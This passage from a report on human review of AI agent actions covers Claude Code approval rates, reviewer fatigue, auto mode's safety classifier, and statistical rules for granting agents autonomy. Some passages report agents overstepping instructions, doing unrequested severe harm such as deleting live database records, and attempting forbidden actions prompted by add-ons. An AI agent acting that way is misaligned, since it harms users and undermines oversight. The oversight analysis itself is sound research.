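Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, though longer sessions may also have attracted different people or tasks. Fatigue can't explain why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and people protecting their own files might take more care. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to justify a change to its product.

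Some reviewers fail because they don't have the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Approving an ordinary-looking installation script, for example, also authorises whatever code the script contains. These reports show that a rested, careful reviewer can approve something harmful if the prompt doesn't show its effect. They can't show how often reviewers fail, because they leave out the reviews that went well.

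### Approvals in Claude Code

Claude Code provides rare data on approvals in everyday use. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automatic permissions in March, Claude Code asked users by default before every file write and shell command (a text instruction to the computer). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, the company reported 97%. The figures may cover different users or prompts, so they don't establish that approval rose.

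A rate of 97% would have passed the Cloud Security Alliance's test for a promotion, but Anthropic read it as a sign that many users approve commands without looking. The rate alone supports neither view, because most prompts are probably for harmless commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The experiment with testers is much better evidence that people overlook dangerous commands.

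Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task, so they are willing to disagree with the agent when the question seems to deserve their attention. But a plan gives them more to object to, since they may dislike the approach even if nothing in it is dangerous. If an organisation pooled plans and commands into one approval rate, that rate would mostly reflect the proportion of each.

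Before auto mode, users who were tired of approval prompts could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated space where it can do little damage, or use a setting that removed every prompt. Anthropic built auto mode to replace that setting. Instead of the user, a classifier (a second AI model) checks the riskier actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or that the user didn't authorise. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier let 17% through. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

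In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, where it replaced manual approval as well. Anthropic justified the change by comparing auto mode with how users actually behave. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did. So Anthropic reduced human review largely because it had stopped believing that the approvals meant much, not because Claude Code had gained autonomy through a good record of approvals, as the shop's system would.

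### Trust, fatigue or different users

Even before auto mode, experienced users gave Claude Code more freedom than new users did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users may have come to trust the agent or grown tired of approval prompts, or the people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who don't.

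The best evidence for trust comes from how often users interrupt the agent. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), while experienced users interrupted it in around 9%. People who had stopped paying attention probably wouldn't interrupt more often. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with justified trust, though a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded.

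But users also interrupt for reasons other than to correct the agent. In 32% of interruptions, they gave missing technical context or corrected the agent. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. And people who approve every action have less reason to interrupt, so some of the increase in interruptions comes from users no longer approving each action.

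Fatigue is plausible too, given how badly the testers did after 50 prompts. However, that experiment measured attention within a session, while automatic approval increased over hundreds of sessions. Some users may have disliked the default from the start and taken a while to change it.

The mix of users can affect the average rate of automatic approval. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so someone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from their first week. Claude Code's user base also doubled between January and mid-February. If newcomers approve more actions by hand, the overall rate of automatic approval could fall even while every individual's rate rises.

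All three explanations probably contribute, but Anthropic's figures can't show how much each one does. To find out, a researcher would have to follow the same users from their first session and count how many of their agents' harmful actions they caught. If the users' trust were justified, they would hand over the kinds of work in which the agent rarely went wrong, and they would still notice when it did.

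### What disagreement adds

The shop can learn more by examining its corrections than by counting them. In its first window, reviewers edited six drafts and rejected four. An edited greeting, a changed amount and a refused refund each count as one correction, although only some of them concern a wrong refund. If the ledger stores the reviewer's reason, the shop can separate mistakes from matters of taste. It can also set aside cases where the reviewer knew something the system couldn't have known, such as a policy change that morning.

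Reasons also help reviewers spot patterns. If seven of the ten corrections concern damaged goods, the shop has found one weak skill and can keep reviewing those refunds while others go ahead. GitLab recommends checking whether an agent keeps stopping for the same kind of reason, and the same check works for corrections.

Corrections can cluster around a reviewer instead. Suppose the shop assigns drafts at random, and over several hundred drafts one employee corrects 12% while another corrects 1%. The difference then comes much more from the employees than from the system. One may be fussy or the other careless, and the shop has to look at the drafts to find out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking how a person's acceptance rate changes with fatigue, which the shop could do by comparing the rates at the start and end of each shift. It also recommends that nobody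 oversee work if they benefit from its approval. For instance, an employee with a target for closed complaints has a reason to approve drafts.

The shop might also ask two people to review the same drafts. When they disagree about whether a refund is right, at least one of them must be mistaken, but the number of disagreements reveals little about the kind of mistakes they make. If reviewers make their mistakes independently, two fresh reviewers would disagree about 53 of the 1,000 drafts and two tired ones about 51. For the fresh pair, about 35 of the 53 would be correct drafts that one person needlessly changed, while for the tired pair, about 42 of the 51 would be wrong drafts that one person missed. A third person who worked out the right answer for each disputed draft could therefore tell the pairs apart.

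Agreement between reviewers doesn't guarantee quality either, because two people who approve everything will always agree. Real reviewers are also likely to miss the same difficult cases, so the drafts they disagree on would contain only some of the mistakes.

### Counting edited drafts

The shop's policy of counting only unchanged drafts as approved matters more when reviewers edit most drafts. Suppose its system also writes emails to customers. Of the last 100 drafts, reviewers sent 40 unchanged, edited 56 before sending and rejected four. The approval rate is 40% under the shop's policy, but it would be 96% if edited drafts also counted as approved.

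Schachter, in *Earned Autonomy*, describes a system for game studios that at first counted every edited draft as a full approval. Agents gained the right to act alone on work that people were quietly rewriting. He then began to measure edit distance, the number of single characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, expressed as a share of the text. Each draft now adds to a count of successes or failures:

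| Reviewer's decision | Added to successes | Added to failures |
|---|---|---|
| Approves without changes | 1 | 0 |
| Changes 1–15% | 0.7 | 0 |
| Changes 16–40% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Changes 41–70% | 0 | 0 |
| Changes 71% or more | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rejects | 0 | 2 |

Both counts start at 1, and the trust score is successes divided by the total. A rejection weighs twice as much as a clean approval because Schachter considers a wrong action by an unsupervised agent much worse than an unnecessary review.

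Under his original rule, the shop's emails would score 97 out of 106, or 92%, above the 85% he requires before an agent acts without asking. Suppose 20 of the 56 edits were minor, 16 moderate, 12 major and eight near-complete rewrites. Under the new rule, the score would fall to 82%, so the system would have to keep giving people a chance to stop its emails before they go out.

The new rule still has a serious flaw, because an edit of up to 70% never counts as a failure. An agent whose every draft needed moderate rework would have 31 successes and one failure after 100 drafts, a score of 97%. It would then meet Schachter's trust and uncertainty thresholds for acting alone. The edits would only delay it from reaching them. A simple fix would be to split each draft between the two counts, so that a moderate edit added 0.3 to successes and 0.7 to failures. The same agent would then score about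 30%.

Edit distance also measures how much text a reviewer changed, not how much the change mattered. Changing a $20 refund to $200 adds one character, while making a correct email friendlier might replace half its words. The shop would do better to score the amount and the decision to pay separately from the wording. Schachter reports that scores matched quality after he introduced the rule, but he gives no measurements.

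### Outputs without a grade

An approval rate, like AIP's accuracy figure, covers only the outputs that someone judged. Suppose the shop's reviewers decide on 800 of 1,000 drafts and put off the 200 most confusing. They approve 776 of the 800, or 97%. If they had judged the other 200 and approved half, the rate for all 1,000 would have been about 88%.

Claude Code's 97% approval rate leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A user who writes such a rule has not judged each action it later allows. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

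A reviewer can also look at an output without deciding whether to approve it. In the last tenth of the reviews studied by Yu and colleagues, reviewers approved 42.4% of the agents' changes and requested revisions to 5.6%. About half the reviews ended in neither. Leaving those out would raise the approval rate from 42% to about 88%, so an organisation has to decide how to treat them before it compares an approval rate with a threshold.

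### Errors that appear after approval

Some mistakes can't be seen until after the reviewer has decided. A parcel refunded as lost may arrive the following week, or the shop may learn a month later that a customer it refunded had also got the money back through her bank. The ledger records both refunds as approved. If the shop approves 97 of every 100 proposed refunds and four of those 97 turn out to be wrong, only 93 were both approved and right.

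Claude Code users have approved serious mistakes too. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety checks had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent had done severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting records from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. These aren't error rates for either mode, because users chose their own mode and the sample contains only flagged sessions. An approval rate would count users' approvals of those harmful actions in the agent's favour.

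The shop can link each error discovered later to the original approval and calculate a second rate from refunds that are at least a month old. This rate would be more accurate but slower to show a change in the system. It would also be more likely to miss overpayments than underpayments, because customers are more likely to complain when they receive too little money.

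## How high should the bar be, and how many approvals are enough?

The shop's 95% bar is a round number, like the 95% in the Agentic Trust Framework. The shop can work out a better bar from what reviews and mistakes cost.

### A bar from costs

Let c be the cost of a review, L the loss from a wrong output, e the error rate and d the catch rate. Without review, each output costs the shop eL on average. With review, it costs c + e(1 − d)L, because reviewers miss some mistakes. Review is therefore worth paying for while

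e > c / (dL)

This bar is a maximum error rate, whereas the shop's old one was a minimum approval rate. It is 2 / (0.8 × 200), or 1.25%, if c is $2, L is $200 and reviewers catch 80% of wrong drafts. At that error rate, 1,000 refunds cost the shop $2,500 with or without review. Without review, it pays for 12.5 wrong refunds, and with review, it pays $2,000 for the reviews and $500 for the mistakes that reviewers miss.

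A 5% error rate would be four times this bar. Letting the system pay 1,000 refunds a day unchecked would cost $10,000 a day in mistakes, while reviewing them all would cost $4,000, including the mistakes reviewers missed. So even if reviewers caught every mistake, a 95% approval rate would be much too low for these refunds. If a wrong refund cost $20,000, the bar would be 0.0125%, or one wrong draft in 8,000.

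*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. It gives reviewed work a separate error rate, which includes mistakes that reviewers introduce. If 1% of the shop's refunds were wrong after review, regardless of how good the drafts were, review would be worthwhile only if more than 2% of drafts were wrong. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) accounts for reviewers both raising false alarms and missing real problems, and shows that a single limit can't handle both kinds of mistake when their costs differ. If the shop loses more by refusing a genuine claim than by paying a false one, it needs a stricter bar for refusals.

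If the shop's reviewers caught 13.6% of mistakes, the rate Anthropic measured among its testers, the shop's bar would rise to about 7.4%, because reviewers who miss most mistakes are hardly worth paying. A shop with careless reviewers could then justify promoting a much worse system. It would do better to find out why they miss so much before using their catch rate to reduce review.

Catch rates can also fall for sensible reasons. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who chooses how long to search each draft. In one example, finding a mistake takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. Checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that level, the reviewer does best to search less as the system improves, so that 0.85% of drafts still go out wrong. This reviewer would catch about 92% of mistakes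 if 10% of drafts were wrong, but only 58% if 2% were. A catch rate measured when the system was new may therefore overstate the current one by the time the shop considers a promotion.

Lijo also calculates the time lost by misjudging a system that is often wrong. A reviewer who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra mistakes. A reviewer who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about seven minutes. Lijo tested underestimation on an AI reviewer checking figures in short business briefs. The AI reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when told the error rate was a tenth of its true value, and in none when told the true rate. Human reviewers may behave differently, but the calculation supports comparing the bar with a cautious estimate of the error rate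 instead of the rate observed so far.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the system drafts n refunds and all of them are right. If its true error rate is e and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for e gives the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 20 drafts with no errors, the upper bound on the system's error rate is 13.9%, meaning that any higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20. The bound falls to 5.8% after 50 clean drafts and 1.2% after 250, the number of cases in a Utah pilot of prescription renewals.

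Turning the formula round gives the number of clean drafts the shop needs for each bar:

| Cost of a wrong refund | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean drafts needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 12.5% | 23 |
| $200 | 1.25% | 239 |
| $2,000 | 0.125% | 2,396 |
| $20,000 | 0.0125% | 23,965 |

At 1,000 refunds a day, the shop could collect 239 approvals in a morning. But if it handled only ten $20,000 refunds a day, collecting 23,965 approvals for them would take more than six years, and the software would be unlikely to stay the same for that long.

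Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use this formula to criticise rules that promote an agent after ten clean approvals. They argue that ten successes can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%, and so can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the next action fails is lower, at one in 12. They suggest 29 clean runs for writing documentation, where they would tolerate a 10% failure rate, 59 for ordinary commands (5%), and 149 for changes to business software (2%). They acknowledge that their own product still uses ten for everything.

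Doctors and regulators have the same problem when no patient in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the 3/n shortcut in medical literature to 1975. It also notes that the shortcut can make a side effect nobody saw look more common than it is. The same applies to a new agent, whose upper bound is high because its record is short. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against calling a drug safe because a trial recorded no harm, and says to consider how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

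The 239 drafts in the table all have to be correct, but the shop's reviewers may approve drafts that contain mistakes. If reviewers catch 80% of mistakes, an error rate of 1.25% leads to corrections in only 1% of drafts, so the shop needs 299 approvals in a row to reach the same conclusion as it would from 239 correct drafts. If they catch only 13.6%, it needs about 1,760. Both numbers assume that the shop knows its catch rate and that reviewers never correct a good draft.

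The cases must also be independent. If the 239 drafts came in 24 batches of near-identical complaints about the same faulty products, the evidence might be worth little more than 24 separate cases, and the upper bound would be about 12%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives a similar warning about invoices from one supplier. The formula also assumes that the system and the mix of customers stay the same across all the drafts.

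Even when these assumptions hold, an agent that passes can still make mistakes. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 actions. A shop that can tolerate only a certain number of wrong refunds per quarter should use that limit to work out the error rate it can accept.

### Records that contain errors

A rule that allows no mistakes rejects many good systems. A system that gets one draft in 400 wrong (0.25%, a fifth of the shop's bar) has only a 55% chance of getting 239 in a row right. The shop could instead plan a larger sample and allow a mistake or two. Allowing one mistake in 378 drafts, or two in 502, gives about the same assurance as allowing none in 239. The good system's chance of passing rises to 76% with 378 drafts and 87% with 502.

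These sample sizes come from the exact binomial method. Its upper bound is the highest error rate that would still, 5% of the time, produce a record at least as good as the one observed. If one system gets nine of ten drafts right and another gets 90 of 100, both are wrong 10% of the time, but the upper bound is 39.4% for the first and 16.4% for the second.

The uncertainty can also be described with a Beta posterior, a curve showing how plausible each error rate is, given the record and a starting assumption. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, the curve after s correct drafts and f wrong ones is Beta(f + 1, s + 1). With nine of ten drafts correct, there is a 32% chance that the true error rate is above 20%. With 90 of 100 correct, that chance is about 0.5%. The 95% upper limits on the error rate are 36.4% and 16.2%, close to the exact bounds. Many people find this approach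 easier to interpret because it gives the probability that the system meets the bar, although that probability depends on the starting assumption.

The textbook method, which takes the average and adds a margin from the bell curve, works badly with so few cases. For nine correct drafts out of ten, it gives an error rate between −9% and 29%. After an error-free record of any length, its margin is zero, which implies certainty that the system never makes mistakes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results with known success rates and found that even with 100 questions, the method's "95%" ranges contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Beta posterior or the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the textbook formula. They consider the exact binomial range wider than necessary, but the shop may accept a wider range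 when its money is at stake.

Schachter also uses a Beta curve, and he distinguishes a low score from a short record. He measures uncertainty as 2 / (n + 2), where n is the number of observations. An agent may act alone if its uncertainty is at most 0.15 and its trust score is at least 85%. Twelve approvals with no rejections meet both conditions, but twelve error-free outputs can't rule out an error rate of 22%.

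Schachter's design has a further check, which multiplies the stakes, the chance of failure and the uncertainty. A long record makes the uncertainty, and therefore the product, tiny. An agent with a score of 86% over 1,000 observations gets about 0.0003 even at the highest possible stakes, and Schachter treats 0.0004 as practically zero. The agent would therefore act alone despite a known failure rate of about 14%. If those failures were wrong refunds, they would cost the shop $28 per refund to save a $2 review. The product estimates how much people would learn from another review, but they also need reviews to stop mistakes.

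### Checking every day

All these sample sizes are for a shop that fixes the number of drafts in advance and checks the approval rate only once. In practice, a manager may check the rate every evening and promote the system the first time it passes.

Suppose reviewers correct 10% of the drafts and this never changes. If the shop looks at the last 100 drafts each day, the system has a 5.8% chance each day of reaching a 95% approval rate. Over 60 days, it has a 97% chance of doing so at least once. It also has about a 37% chance of reaching a 97% approval rate, the rate that got the shop's system promoted, on at least one of those days.

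Rules that require a run of successes have the same weakness. In Taneja and Weber's design, a rejection resets the count to zero. They calculate that an agent with a 5% failure rate needs an average of 392 approval decisions to get 59 approvals in a row. They present this as the work required for promotion, but it also means that an agent at the limit of what the organisation tolerates will eventually pass. A refund system that was wrong 2% of the time would take about 6,200 drafts on average to produce 239 clean ones in a row, which is less than a week at 1,000 drafts a day.

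*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured this effect in simulated contests between six equally good AI models. When the researchers checked the results 200 times, standard methods meant to find a false difference at most 5% of the time found one in 30% to 51% of runs. With a single planned check, the same methods erred in less than 4%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) also found severely inflated false positive rates in simulated surveys when researchers tested the results after every ten respondents. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adds that an outsider often can't detect the problem from the data alone, because a record cut off at a lucky moment looks like any other. The shop should therefore write down its stopping rule before the first draft.

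One remedy is to plan a few checks and divide the 5% risk among them. With five checks at 1% risk each, passing would require 367 clean drafts instead of 239. This method is crude but easy to explain to a manager.

Abraham Wald's sequential test, developed in the 1940s for factory quality control, lets the shop look after every draft. It compares two possibilities. Say the bad system is wrong 1.25% of the time, exactly at the bar, and the good one 0.25% of the time. The shop keeps a running score, which starts at 1 and shows how much better the good system explains the record than the bad one does:

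- After a correct draft, the shop multiplies the score by 0.9975 / 0.9875, or about 1.0101.
- After a wrong draft, it multiplies the score by 0.0025 / 0.0125, or 0.2.
- If the score reaches 20, the shop promotes the system.
- If it falls to 1/20, the shop ends the trial and keeps reviewing.

If the first 99 drafts are correct and the hundredth is wrong, the score climbs to 2.71 and then drops to 0.54. The system then needs 359 correct drafts in a row to reach 20, which would get it promoted after draft 459. If two of the first 24 drafts had been wrong, the trial would already have ended.

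A system that is wrong 1.25% of the time or more has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the shop looks. The good system has at most a 5% chance of failing. In return, the shop needs somewhat more drafts than it would with a single planned look:

| Wrong drafts so far | Drafts needed with one planned look | Drafts needed when checking every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 239 | 298 |
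| 1 | 378 | 459 |
| 2 | 502 | 619 |

The shop has to choose one row of the middle column in advance, while the sequential test can end at any row of the last column. The guarantee covers only one trial, so if the shop restarts the trial whenever a system fails, it gives a bad system another chance to pass.

*Always Valid Inference* (2015) brought similar methods to online experiments, where companies watch results as they arrive. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a confidence sequence, a series of ranges, updated at each look, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. Its simplest version allows a small share of the 5% risk of error at each look, and the shares shrink quickly enough that their total never exceeds 5%. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops testing as soon as the whole range is either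 above or below the limit.

When errors are rare, the number of approvals needed depends heavily on the statistical method. The simple confidence sequence in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* would need about 86,000 clean drafts to establish an error rate below 1.25%, compared with 298 for Wald's test. Both keep the risk of a false promotion within 5%, but the confidence sequence needs more drafts because it is designed for any measurement between 0 and 1 and doesn't take advantage of the low variance of rare errors. A shop that used it would pay for reviews for almost three months longer than necessary.

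Some statisticians reject the whole concern. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that a Bayesian estimate, such as the Beta posterior, stays valid whatever made someone stop collecting data. This is true on average over many systems. If the starting assumption fairly describes the systems the shop might try, about 95% or more of those it promotes at 95% probability will be good enough. But that doesn't limit the chance that one particular bad system passes. The argument also requires cases to arrive in random order. Customer complaints don't, and those after Christmas may be quite unlike those in March.

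### One bar for many tasks

Suppose 900 of the shop's 1,000 daily drafts concern double charges, and the system gets 0.2% of them wrong. The other 100 concern damaged goods, and it gets 10% of those wrong. The overall error rate is 1.18%, so the system passes the 1.25% bar even though its error rate on damaged goods is eight times that limit.

| Daily policy | Cost of reviews | Cost of wrong refunds | Total |
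|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | $2,000 | $472 | $2,472 |
| Review nothing | $0 | $2,360 | $2,360 |
| Review only damaged goods | $200 | $760 | $960 |

With the combined record, the shop would stop all review and save $112 a day, whereas with two records it would save more than $1,500 a day. When reviewers have time for only some cases, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* recommends sending them the ones where review saves the most. It also proves that each additional case reviewed saves less than the one before.

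*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that any weighted average can hide poor work on a critical task, as the AWS trust score can hide a zero for safety. The paper therefore sets a separate error limit for each critical task and compares that limit with the upper bound. An average may still help choose between systems that have met every limit.

Keeping separate records requires more evidence. If the shop splits refunds into ten kinds, it needs 239 clean drafts of each, which would take ten years for a kind that comes up twice a month. Each separate decision also adds a chance of error. Taneja and Weber estimate that an operator with 100 separate records should expect about five false promotions at a 5% risk each. The number would be that high only if all 100 agents were right at the limit, but the total risk still grows with the number of records.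 To keep the total for ten kinds within 5%, the shop could allow 0.5% for each and require 422 clean drafts of each instead of 239.

The shop can also count part of one task's record toward another's. If the system has handled 500 lost parcels without a mistake, the shop might start its record for late parcels as though it had already seen 50 clean drafts, leaving 189 to go. Taneja and Weber considered similar sharing but preferred to keep every record separate, because they want each promotion to follow from a simple count. The risk is that the shop wrongly assumes two tasks are alike. Late parcels probably resemble lost ones, but damaged goods may require the system to judge a photograph, which it has never had to do.

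### Actions that no record can unlock

The shop might recall a product and ask the system to draft one bulk refund for everybody who bought it. A mistake could cost $2 million, and a careful review by several employees costs $200. If they catch 80% of mistakes, the bar is again 0.0125%, so the system would need about 24,000 clean bulk refunds. At ten a year, this would take 2,400 years.

Rare disasters also make it hard to set the bar for ordinary work. If one wrong refund in every 1,000 cost $1 million instead of $200, the average loss would be about $1,200 and the bar would drop from 1.25% to 0.2%. A shop that had seen only a handful of wrong refunds would almost certainly not have seen the expensive one, so it would keep using $200 as the average loss.

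For such actions, an organisation can set a fixed ceiling on the trust level that no record of approvals can raise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends always requiring human approval for irreversible actions with wide effects when the possible damage is more than the record can justify. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) lets good evidence widen an agent's authority only up to a ceiling set by the person or organisation it acts for. Shajari's test on a simulated trading system shows that software can apply this rule, but not that the rule prevents harm.

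Taneja and Weber permanently forbid 13 of their 33 types of action, including reading passwords, deleting repositories and running code straight from the internet. They tested this with an AI agent that followed the instructions of 53 published add-ons. The agent attempted a forbidden action with 23 of them, and their software stopped it each time. With so few cases, the true success rate could be as low as 85%. The software can also only stop actions it recognises, and in a separate test it missed all three attempts to download a program, mark it as runnable and then run it in separate steps.

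A shop that requires approval for refunds over $50 could have the same problem, because ten payments of $45 would need no approval. A spending limit addresses this by applying to the total. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that run groups of computers, sets budgets for money and for the number of changes in a given period. If the shop allowed $5,000 a day in unreviewed refunds for damaged goods, it could lose no more than that in payments before someone looked, even if the system had started getting every refund wrong.

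An undo period reduces the loss from mistakes. Suppose the shop held every payment for a day and could stop half of the wrong ones at no cost. The average loss would fall to $100, the bar would double to 2.5%, and the evidence needed would drop to 119 clean drafts. Schachter's agents wait 10 to 20 minutes before routine actions so that the user can cancel, and the timer pauses when the user is unavailable. He found this more of a relief than full autonomy, but he doesn't use the delay for high-stakes actions because a user may not see the notification.

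The main objection to fixed ceilings is that they keep people reviewing safe work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to relax approvals based on demonstrated performance instead of setting autonomy levels once. Schachter argues that an agent gives people little relief if they have to approve everything. Taneja and Weber's own results partly support the objection. They checked 92 add-ons that instructed a forbidden action and found no sign of malice in any of them. Most of the instructions were ordinary installation steps, but their policy would keep blocking them no matter how many installations had proved harmless.

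A ceiling requires more human review when it covers more of the work. In Taneja and Weber's trial, the forbidden types of action caused 25 of the 170 interruptions. The other 145 involved ordinary commands, which an agent could earn the right to run without approval. For the shop, reviewing 20 large refunds a day would cost about $14,600 a year, less than one $20,000 mistake. Reviewing 500 small refunds a day would cost $365,000 a year and leave the reviewers less attentive when a large one arrived.

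A ceiling can also change for reasons other than a good record. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a company could give its system more freedom as the company gets better at reversing changes. If the shop began to keep deleted accounts for 30 days, an employee could undo a wrong deletion in a few minutes, and the customer wouldn't lose their whole order history. The shop could then reasonably let a record of approvals count towards deletions.

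## Can the line between acting and asking be learned from approvals?

A trust level applies one rule to a whole class of actions. Software could instead predict whether the reviewer would approve each proposed action. It would allow the action if approval was very likely, block it if very unlikely, and ask otherwise. In some coding agents, such as Claude Code, users already write rules about what to allow, ask about or deny (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, 2026). *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) trains a model to sort each action into execute, ask or refuse, using a dataset built for the purpose. Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, proposes learning when to allow, ask or block from one reviewer's decisions.

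### From one approval to a prediction

Ou's software, a "policy gateway", sits between an agent and its tools. It records each proposed action (the tool, its settings and its target) and the context, such as the task and the state of the project. A reviewer might approve writing a file to a project's source folder, then deny DROP, a database command that deletes a table. Ou's model accepts only approvals and denials, so the shop would have to decide how to count an edited refund.

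Ou assumes that every action x has a hidden score, f(x), for how well the reviewer tolerates its risk. The same person may decide differently on different days, so the score determines only the probability of approval. A formula called a probit link converts one into the other:

chance of approval = Φ(f(x))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the score. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of approval, 2 means 98% and −2 means 2%. The file write presumably has a high score and DROP a low one, but nobody can observe either score directly.

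Ou estimates the scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical method based on the assumption that similar actions have similar scores. The method multiplies three measures of similarity, for the actions, their contexts and when they happened. Approving the file write therefore also raises the estimate for writing to the test folder, and denying DROP lowers the estimate for TRUNCATE, which empties a table.

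For each new action, the method produces a best estimate of the score, μ, and a variance, σ², which is larger when there is less relevant evidence. The predicted chance of approval is then:

p = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Uncertainty pulls the prediction, p, towards 50%. If μ is 2, p is 98% when the variance is close to zero but only 84% when it is 3. The gateway allows the action if p is above an upper threshold, blocks it if p is below a lower one, and otherwise asks. A tool with no history starts between the two thresholds, so the gateway asks about it.

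Suppose every approval rate is equally plausible at first, which in this model means that μ is 0 and σ² is 1. Suppose also that the two file writes have a similarity of 0.8, as do the two database commands, and that file writes reveal nothing about databases. One approval and one denial then change the predictions as follows:

| Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the source folder (approved) | 50% | 67% |
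| Write to the test folder | 50% | 63% |
| DROP (denied) | 50% | 33% |
| TRUNCATE | 50% | 37% |

With thresholds of 90% and 10%, the gateway would still ask about all four. It would start allowing the first write after nine approvals in a row, when p reaches 91%. Even a threshold of 98.75%, which matches the shop's 1.25% bar, would take only 79 approvals, while the shop needed 239 clean drafts earlier. The gateway needs fewer because p is an average over all plausible scores, with no margin for bad luck.

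Old decisions gradually lose influence. Ou multiplies the similarity of two decisions by e^(−gap/λ), where the gap is the time between them and λ sets how quickly old decisions fade. When the gap equals λ, the similarity falls to 37% of its original value, and the approval that had raised the first write to 67% would raise it only to 56%. Ou includes this decay because a reviewer may grow more permissive with familiar work or more cautious in a new project.

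### A simulated reviewer

Ou found no public dataset that follows one person's approvals over time, so he or she used a synthetic reviewer, a formula that produced approvals and denials. The agent had 18 tools, and their targets had eight levels of sensitivity. The formula became more likely to approve actions as a run went on, then abruptly less likely at decision 750. Ou ran the simulation with six random seeds, for 1,500 decisions each. In each run, the gateway learned from the first 560 decisions, Ou tuned the thresholds on the next 490 (the validation phase), and the last 450 were the test.

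In the validation phase, the gateway decided 68% of actions without asking, and 97.3% of those decisions were correct. Its false-allow rate, for actions it wrongly let through, was 2.4%. These figures may be inflated because the tuning took place in the same phase, but accuracy was higher in the test, at 99.7%, with 64% of actions decided automatically. Ou had expected the gateway eventually to approve 85–90% of actions by itself.

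Sharing evidence between similar actions made a large difference. A version that learned about each tool separately decided every validation action automatically, but only 69% of its decisions were correct. Ou also tested writing to a test folder that the gateway had never asked about. The gateway made the right decision 98.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the version without sharing. The gain depends on a good measure of similarity. Ou could design one for a simulated world, but the shop would have to work out its own.

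Over the last 940 decisions, the gateway asked an average of 508 questions, which Ou describes as about 1.8 times fewer than asking every time. But it asked about 32% of actions in validation and 36% in the test, which would imply only about 315 questions. Ou doesn't explain the difference, so the saving is uncertain even within the simulation.

### What the gateway stops asking about

Ou also found that asking only about uncertain actions was no better for learning the reviewer's preferences than asking at random. With the same number of questions, the gateway placed 76.5% of actions on the correct side of the line when it asked about uncertain actions and 78.4% when it asked at random, a small difference that varied between runs. Random questions also did slightly better in a separate comparison, both when the synthetic reviewer's trust changed suddenly (76.2% against 75.8%) and when it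 did not (83.9% against 80.6%).

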